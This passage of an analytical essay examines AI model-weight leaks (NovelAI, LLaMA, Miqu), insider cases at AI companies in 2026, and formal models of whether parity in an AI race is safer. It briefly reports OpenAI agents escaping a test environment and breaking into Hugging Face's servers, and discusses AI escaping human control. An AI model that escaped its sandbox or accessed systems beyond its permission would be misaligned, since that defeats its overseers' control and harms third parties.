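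North Korea is still expanding its uranium enrichment program. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported in September that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades. By late October, builders had also finished the outside of an extension to the original plant there, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear watchdog* (2026). The IAEA relies on satellite images and published material because North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that the country was running four enrichment plants every day.

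## Leaked AI models: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Between October 2022 and January 2024, model weights leaked from NovelAI, Meta and the French company Mistral. Unlike Khan's centrifuges, the leaked models were in use within days. Some people who spread the files talked about breaking up corporate power, but those who first released them left almost no explanation.

### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI is a paid service that writes stories and draws pictures, mostly in the style of Japanese animation. Its owner, Anlatan, adapted the picture model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had published in August 2022. On 6 October 2022, three days after the picture service opened, someone broke into NovelAI's private code repositories. The source code and model weights soon circulated online.

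If the company's account is right, the thief was an outsider, so this was not an insider leak to preserve a balance of power, whatever the thief's motive. NovelAI was also a small firm selling a modified version of a free model, and it had no significant monopoly.

The company could not get its files back. In a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) listed 23 copies of one project that linked to the stolen software. It complained that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code.

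AUTOMATIC1111, the developer of the most popular free program for running Stable Diffusion, quickly made it work with the leaked model. According to the Chinese guide site novelai.dev, a Reddit post said that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had condemned this and accused the developer of stealing code, which the developer denied. If the post was accurate, Mostaque, who had made his name by giving a model away, did not think that believing in open models justified taking one that its owner had kept private.

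### How LLaMA reached 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. Meta reported that the second-smallest did better on most tests than GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

Researchers could apply for the weights through an online form, and Meta emailed a personal download link to those it approved. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said this was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

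About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent, a link for downloading files from other users' computers, on the anonymous message board 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, and Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to 2 March. The magazine says llamanon posted it in a thread where people tried out role-play with chatbots, but doesn't report llamanon giving a reason for the leak.

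The best evidence about the source comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn. While waiting for the slow torrent, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. Presser concluded that the leaker was an outside researcher, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. He is probably right, although the applicant might have shared the files privately with someone who then posted them. Meta has never publicly identified the leaker.

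Presser told his followers about the link, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. He was at a party at two in the morning, but he went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that did not charge for downloads. The four models totaled 235 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of their 117 billion parameters. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views.

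Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, proposing that the company add the torrent link to its instructions. According to its title, the change would save bandwidth. The request also linked to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at the application process. Meta left the request up for days, which led anonymous commenters on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* to suspect a publicity stunt.

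### Meta's takedown notices and the senators' letter

Meta's notices count against that suspicion. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to remove copies of LLaMA. In one notice, quoted by Vice, Meta called the copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". On 20 March Meta filed a copyright complaint with GitHub against Presser's download script, and GitHub removed it the next day. By then the torrent had been spreading for more than two weeks.

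A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy to Vice, saying that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the strategy still balanced responsibility with openness.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. They thought Meta should have expected it, because the company had given the full model to so many people with few safeguards. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks of fraud and other abuse beforehand. The senators focused more on Meta's decision to share the model than on the person who broke Meta's terms by leaking it.

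Meta could hardly have expected LLaMA to stay private after distributing it so widely. Even if each of 4,000 recipients had only a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, and each decided independently, the chance that nobody would leak them was about 2 per cent (0.999^4,000).

### Miqu and the over-enthusiastic customer

In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. The same day, according to The Decoder, an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan. On one benchmark it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4. It did so well in tests that people began to guess where it came from. Some suspected that Mistral, which was known for releasing models without fanfare, had leaked it deliberately.

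Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made for a few customers by retraining Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. VentureBeat also quotes Mensch as saying that the main training finished the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, which made the leaked model about four months old.

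Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. He left a comment there suggesting that the uploader might give Mistral some credit.

The employee has not given a public account of the leak. A watermark can help a company trace a leaked copy, but not determine why someone leaked it. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic," which suggests an admirer who wanted to show off a good model, but he had reason to make the leak sound harmless while Mistral was courting both customers and open-source developers.

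### Why customers and research partners count as insiders

None of the people behind these leaks is known to have worked for the developer. The LLaMA and Miqu leakers' jobs gave them authorised access to models that Meta and Mistral were keeping from the public, so they still count as insiders who broke the companies' trust.

The same was true of several people in the earlier cases. Khan worked for a subcontractor of Urenco. Fuchs and May came to the atomic project through Britain, a partner of the United States. In each case, the owner of the technology relied partly on others to judge whom to trust.

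Partners may also be a greater risk than staff. An employee has a salary, colleagues and perhaps company shares to lose, while an outside researcher who breaks a licence may lose only access to the next model. A partner's duty to the developer is also easier to forget, since it may be only a form on a website. But a developer can limit what partners receive. Mistral gave its customers a compressed copy of one model, so a customer's employee could leak only that copy.

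### Free software, corporate control and mischief

Three different motives could lie behind these leaks, and only one of them resembles a wish for balance.

Someone who believes in free software thinks people should be able to inspect, change and share the programs they use. That person would want the weights published even if ten equal companies were competing.

People who dislike corporate control worry about what a few companies will do with a technology that everyone else needs. This worry resembles the leaker's first claim, that monopoly is dangerous, but it concerns companies rather than a state. The worry should fade once there is enough competition.

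Mischief needs no theory about power. A person may enjoy embarrassing a large company, or want a chatbot without restrictions.

Presser expressed all three. He called "power to the people" an overused phrase but thought individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He looked forward to a personal assistant that would be "all yours, rather than one company's". He also plainly enjoyed himself, calling the working link a "secret cheat code". He noted that critics of open models often ask whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, and answered, "No, but we're not there yet". He therefore accepted that a model could become too dangerous to share, which someone who believed unconditionally in free software would not.

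Presser also argued that his own views hardly mattered because determined people could already get the files from the torrent. Anyone who reshares a leaked file can make this argument. It has some merit, but his copy downloaded several times faster than the torrent, and he assumed that thousands of people had used it.

Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones for The Verge and found that they matched. He thought open systems were a net good because they prevented "some monopoly situation" in which only OpenAI and a few others could offer complex models. The programmer Simon Willison likewise wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that the technology was too important for a small group of companies to control entirely.

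But neither of them is known to have leaked anything, and Presser was not an insider. Llamanon may not have agreed with the people who welcomed the leak. The only evidence of llamanon's motive is a post in a role-play thread, which fits a hobbyist who wanted to share a new model at least as well as it fits an opponent of monopoly. Yet another person may have filed the request on Meta's page. Because the leakers' reasons are unknown in both the LLaMA and Miqu cases, neither can be counted as a leak meant to prevent a monopoly.

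LLaMA would also have been an odd choice for someone who wanted a balance of power. Di Ferrante was worried about OpenAI, but the leaked model belonged to Meta, one of OpenAI's challengers, which was already sharing its work with thousands of outsiders. If Meta had stopped sharing its work in response, the leak would have strengthened the companies that had kept their models closed.

Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that trains open models, made a similar objection. She told The Verge that failing to respect "good faith attempts to disseminate technology" would make it harder for people to release things. Her laboratory was also evidence against the leaker's fourth claim, that lawful means would not be enough, because it had been building and publishing its own models since before LLaMA existed. Presser, who had helped to start EleutherAI, knew how slow this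 was, as its volunteers had needed several months just to organise the training data.

Justine (2023), a developer of llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, wrote in April 2023 about making the benefits of such models more available to the public. The same post told new users to request the weights from Meta. Belief in open software was common among LLaMA users, but it did not commit them to approving of the leak.

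### What people built with LLaMA

LLaMA was hard to use at first. It only continued the text it was given, and many early users thought the results were poor. Presser found that much of the trouble came from Meta's default settings, which, for example, did not penalize repetition. After he changed the settings, he thought the model's answers were close to GPT-3's.

Hardware was a bigger obstacle, because the largest model normally needed eight expensive data-centre chips. Programmers reduced this requirement by storing each parameter less precisely, a method called quantisation. Within days of the leak, a user quoted on Presser's page was running the largest model on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour, using one byte per parameter instead of two.

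The programmer Georgi Gerganov went further with llama.cpp, which he published about a week after the leak. It could use four bits per parameter, a quarter of the original size, which shrank the smallest model from about 13 gigabytes to 4. Willison reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that this model ran on his laptop.

Presser predicted on 6 March that turning LLaMA into something like ChatGPT might take up to two years. A week later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 example instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The process cost less than $600. At the end of March, researchers from several American universities announced Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

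The leak was only partly responsible for this burst of work. University researchers could get LLaMA by applying to Meta, so Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have appeared anyway. The leak mainly gave hobbyists and small companies the original weights. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so anyone who wanted to run Vicuna had to get LLaMA first. Without the leak, far fewer people could have used the tools or improved them.

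The expected harm was slower to appear. After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, without documented cases. Their point was fair in March 2023, but that was very early, and it is hard to tell which model wrote a fraudulent email. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one early abuse, a chatbot that a user prompted to produce hate speech.

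### Meta's decision to publish Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta's *Llama 2* page offered the model to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". Users still had to accept a licence that banned certain uses, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta counted 30 million downloads by late September, according to the news article *Llama 2 AI is O/S*.

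The leak probably made it easier for Meta to decide to give its models away, but nothing shows that Meta would have decided differently without it. Thousands of strangers had improved the company's software for free, and no disaster had followed that anyone could trace to the model. But Meta already shared models with researchers, and its executives had been arguing about openness. One of them warned Zuckerberg that openness could attract regulators' attention, the Times reported. Meta also earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it much less than it would have cost OpenAI, which sold access to its models.

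The decision did more for competition than the leak had. A company that built a product on the leaked LLaMA risked a lawsuit, whereas Mistral could openly retrain Llama 2 and supply customers with the resulting model, which leaked as Miqu.

### The industry letter of July 2026

By 2026 the complaint about concentrated power had moved from hobbyists' forums to the largest technology companies. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Meta was among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

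The letter gives an economic reason and a safety reason to fear concentration. If many organisations can adapt advanced models, competition lowers prices and keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". A few closed models also create single points of failure, because criminals can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong. Open weights let more people look for faults and build defences.

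The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. This resembles the case for parity, but it depends on defence keeping up with attack, not on fear of retaliation. A hospital with a good model may find security flaws in its software before a criminal does, but it cannot deter the criminal without knowing who he is.

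The letter supports a mild form of the leaker's first claim but does not support the fourth. Its signatories want owners to publish their own models and governments to let them. They defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as the Alpaca team did, but they want the law to deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

Many of the letter's signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off American limits on open-weight models. Signing it did not commit OpenAI or Google to publish anything. The companies' interests do not make the argument about concentration wrong, but the letter is a poor guide for anyone who wants a balance between states, because the signatories, according to Fortune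 (2026), presented open weights as a way to keep the United States in the lead.

### Limits of the comparison with a frontier leak

None of the leaked models was at the frontier. Meta compared LLaMA with GPT-3, which was nearly three years old, and OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. Mistral called Miqu old. The leaks helped people who could not afford to train a model, but they did not let anyone catch up with OpenAI, so they cannot show whether it is safer for two rivals to have the most capable models than for only one to have them. The lack of an obvious disaster is also weak evidence about stronger models, as Presser's answer about nuclear weapons implies.

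Hall gave his information to one government, but LLaMA became available to everyone at once, including Meta's competitors, students and spammers. Nobody could choose who would benefit, and no recipient gained a means of restraining OpenAI.

Gerganov, Willison and thousands of others made LLaMA more useful so quickly because the leak was public and they could share their results openly. A government that secretly received a stolen frontier model could not ask the internet for help running it, but it could still use what the public already knew about similar models. That may be a lot, now that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months instead of years.

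## Insiders at AI laboratories since 2024

NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu were all well behind the best models of their day. A closer parallel to Hall would be an employee of a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable AI systems) who gave its model weights or core secrets to a rival to prevent any company or country from having a monopoly. As of 5 December 2026, none of the prominent cases involving insiders at these companies fits. A Google engineer stole secrets to start a business. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for mishandling information, an allegation they dispute. Other employees resigned or signed an open letter.

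The lack of a publicly known case is weak evidence that no such leak has happened. Hall handed over his first report in October 1944, and the public did not learn his name until the mid-1990s. A government that received a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a laboratory that discovered the loss might prefer not to announce it.

### Linwei Ding and Google's computing secrets

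Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer copied and adapted from Google's. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he copied the files onto his own computer.

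The secrets Ding stole described the chips that Google designs for AI, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Together, these train and run large models. Ding's theft resembles Khan's more than Hall's because he too took plans for production equipment. Such plans should stay useful longer than a set of model weights, but anyone using them would still have to make or buy the chips.

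In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria took longer to decide whether prosecutors had proved this. In a June order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was forming.

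On 20 August Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. The evidence merely suggested that late in 2023 Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

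In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". This sounds like an argument for parity, but it is weak evidence of his motive, because he wrote it months after he had finished uploading the files, and anyone applying to such a scheme would want to sound useful to the country. He did not say that an American lead was dangerous. Khan also profited from what he took, but he had written to Bhutto about the danger from India before most of the known transfers.

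Chhabria's reasoning would not help someone who leaked a model to balance power between states. Ding escaped the heavier charges because prosecutors could not show that he meant to help a government. An insider who gave model weights to a rival state to make it America's equal would have that intention, and explaining it would amount to a confession. Such a person would do better in court by claiming to have wanted money, so the real motive might stay hidden even if the leak were discovered.

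The US government still treats Ding's case as a matter of national security. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the government had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in southern California, received a much longer sentence for stealing military technology. He transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. The stolen technologies included systems for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months, the US Department of Justice announced. Two sentences from different judges prove little, but without the espionage counts, Ding's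 theft was legally a commercial crime.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

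On 1 October OpenAI said that it had parted ways with three employees, whom the Wall Street Journal named as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's report that, according to unnamed sources, they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. All three deny wrongdoing.

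The researchers published a joint four-page letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts on social media. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) summarises them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In September, the news site The Information had published concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. All three researchers denied giving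 the site those concerns.

OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in. This is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account, unless OpenAI gave him a reason in private that it chose not to repeat publicly.

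Outsiders do not know what information OpenAI means, who received it, or whether the three were accused of the same thing. Wang's account suggests that they may not have been. OpenAI's silence prevents outsiders from checking its accusations, but it does not show that they are false, since an employer can have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private.

On the public evidence, this was not a leak meant to balance power. OpenAI has complained of mishandled information and broken trust, but has not publicly accused the three of helping a competitor or a foreign government. If the Journal's sources are right, the recipient was an organisation that examines AI models for danger. Information about OpenAI's safety problems might have helped that organisation restrain the company, but would not have made anyone OpenAI's equal. The researchers would most closely resemble whistleblowers,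 though they say they did not break the rules even in that way.

The dismissals may still matter for future leaks. On 11 September, three weeks before OpenAI announced them, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes this post. By October Wang was warning colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. If employees believe her, they will find the leaker's fourth claim, that no lawful means would work, more convincing, whatever OpenAI's real reasons were.

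### Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his view, both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He also called on other employees to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

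Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. He told the news site Axios that he had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He pointed out that he now had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI and might profit from damage to Anthropic, its chief rival, but he attacked both companies in the same posts.

In the interview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped people at the company justify pressing on.

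Rotblat left Los Alamos under orders to tell nobody why, so his resignation could not persuade anyone, but Coxon was free to give his reasons when he quit Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger did not resign with him. People with similar knowledge and fears can reach opposite conclusions about what to do, which is a reason to be wary of deciding alone.

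More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had already published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, so that AI systems would build their own successors without human involvement. According to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, they feared that capabilities would then advance too quickly for people to oversee.

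The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let each participant in a collective slowdown verify that the others were keeping to it. They did not ask their employers to stop, because they accepted that a company or country that slowed down alone might just let its competitors pass.

The proposal resembled what Bohr and Franck's committee had wanted, an agreement that each side could check. Their appeals were secret and came from a few scientists, whereas the employees could publish theirs and had more reason to expect an answer. According to the newsletter, AI company leaders had recently expressed openness to a collective slowdown, and the United States and China reportedly planned talks on AI for September. By the end of September, the leading American companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House, and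 the Washington Post had reported a federal investigation into safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the letter or Coxon's posts caused any of this, and a voluntary pledge may achieve nothing. Still, it would be harder for an insider in 2026 than for Hall to argue that speaking openly was pointless.

### Fear of the technology and fear of its owner

These employees were willing to take moral responsibility for their work. Coxon gave up shares, and a thousand people put pressure on their own industry. But most of them say they fear something different from what Hall feared.

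By his later account, Hall feared a monopoly, which a second owner would end. Balesni wrote in September that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. If the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, it hardly matters who built it, and a second builder increases the chance of such an accident. Someone with this fear has a reason to slow down every laboratory, but no reason to help the one in second place move faster.

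Coxon and the signatories also blame competition for the danger. A leak that brought a rival closer would make the leader hurry more, which by their reasoning would increase the danger. This counts against the leaker's third claim, that parity is safer. The objection would be weaker if a close rival made the leader more willing to negotiate a slowdown, but the signatories asked for tools to verify an agreement and did not ask for a stronger rival.

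There is also no monopoly yet to break. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and with Google, and Chinese developers can learn from American models without a leak. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a Senate committee in April about Chinese companies' "distillation attacks" on American ones, according to CSET (2026). An insider who helped the Chinese companies would be adding to their existing efforts to learn from American models.

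### What might turn this concern towards balance

Any account of what might change such people's minds is conjecture, drawn mostly from the older cases. The most likely cause would be an event that made the technology's owner look more dangerous than the technology itself.

A government takeover could create a monopoly and close employees' lawful outlets at the same time. If the American government merged the leading laboratories into one secret project, employees could no longer leave for a competitor, and secrecy rules might keep them from explaining a resignation, as they kept Rotblat from explaining his. Current proposals stop far short of this. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, but not take ownership of the project. Some signers of the July letter might even welcome a takeover if they thought a single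 project would go more slowly.

Military use might have a similar effect, especially if an employee learned of plans to use a model against a particular country. Coxon expects AI systems that can "hack anything". If a model could disable an enemy's forces before they responded, its owner would have something like the first-strike capability that Waltz thought would undermine deterrence. An employee who saw a plan for such an attack would have better evidence of danger than Hall is known to have had. But many people who object to their own army using a model would object just as strongly to another army having it, so they would be more likely to resign or tell a journalist than to leak the model.

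The third possibility is an open bid for dominance. American politicians already use the word. A Senate committee hearing in June had "American Dominance" in its title, and David Feith, a former White House official, testified there that export controls were important to preserving American advantages over China (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, has likewise urged senators to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. So far, dominance mostly means selling more and staying ahead. An insider would need much stronger evidence, such as a plan to use the lead to dictate terms to other countries, to show that the situation resembles the one Hall described in the 1990s.

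Fear of concentrated power is also respectable enough for a chief executive to voice. Zuckerberg argued in a July newspaper article that it seemed dangerous to think "an extreme concentration of power" was the only safe path for AI. The argument suits him because his company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. But an employee who already distrusted those companies could make the same argument, and might go further than he would.

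Anyone who does act on such an argument may not be among the people who protested in 2026. Signing a public letter suggests some faith in persuasion and draws an employer's attention. Fuchs made no such protest, and his colleagues had no idea what he believed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists staff vetting among the field's needs, but companies would learn little about a person like Fuchs by watching who complains.

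## If a frontier AI model were leaked to a rival power

Suppose an employee of a leading American laboratory copies its best model and gives it to the Chinese government, hoping to keep the United States from being the only country with such a system. We need both engineers' knowledge of AI models and theorists' work on technology races to judge whether the leak would create parity (claim 2) and whether parity would be safer (claim 3).

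### What the weights would give a rival

A government with AI companies of its own could probably have the model running within days, as hobbyists did with LLaMA, and use it for hacking, intelligence analysis or weapons research. The most valuable use might be AI research. Banerjee thinks a model that its developer uses internally but has not released is worth stealing, and imagines a future OpenAI model that makes the company's research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the leader.

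A rival would need enough chips to use a leaked model for research. It would run many copies at once, and those copies would need computers for their experiments. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute could run about a fifth as many copies and would need roughly five times as long for the same training run.

The weights also leave out most of the know-how that went into training them. An insider could supply some of it by also taking training code and internal reports, and by answering the recipient's questions. The model itself might supply more because, unlike a bomb design, a model that is good at AI research could help the recipient's engineers work out how to train its successor. The better the leaked model is at research, the less the missing know-how matters and the more the outcome depends on compute. Without enough compute, the recipient would fall behind again as soon as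 the developer finished its next model.

### How large the gap is now

A leaked model can at most close the gap between the recipient and the model's developer. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The gap is wider for some dangerous skills, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. If anyone can already pay to use the leaked model, the leak saves a Chinese laboratory a few months.

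American officials say Chinese companies have been narrowing the gap without an insider. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about distillation, the method that produced Alpaca. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes millions of requests spread across different accounts and platforms.

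These are one government's accusations against its main competitor, and they don't show how much of China's progress came from distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to make similar models and sell them more cheaply, but could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*).

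A company can only distil a model that it can query, so outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps to itself. The gap between China's best model and the best unreleased American one may therefore be well over three months, and nobody outside the laboratories can measure it. An insider who wanted to change the balance would have to leak an unreleased model.

### How a shrinking lead affects safety

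The best-known formal argument against claim 3 is that a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

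Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can let it win and expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. Or the laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking does not pay as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, and this simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

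The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a leak cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 per cent. A leak that also made the two sides more hostile would raise that chance further. The units are arbitrary, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

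More competitors raise the risk of disaster. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, and everybody knows the results, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no greater than *e*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. A small μ also raises the risk, because teams then gain more from cutting corners than from skill.

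*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time to work with each generation of AI systems before the next one arrives. They therefore make less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

But Armstrong and his colleagues leave out what Hall said he feared, which is what the winner might do to everyone else. If the leader wins safely, the only harm they count is the loser's disappointment. They also assume that a leader who is comfortably ahead uses the lead to take precautions. If a real government would use it to gain control over other countries, shortening the lead might be worth some extra risk of an accident.

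### When a close race is the safer one

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached a result more favorable to the leaker. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has a chance δ₀ of causing a disaster that hurts both. A state that deploys a weaker version, which it understands better, has a smaller chance δ₁. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and each side's payoff from a disaster is −1.

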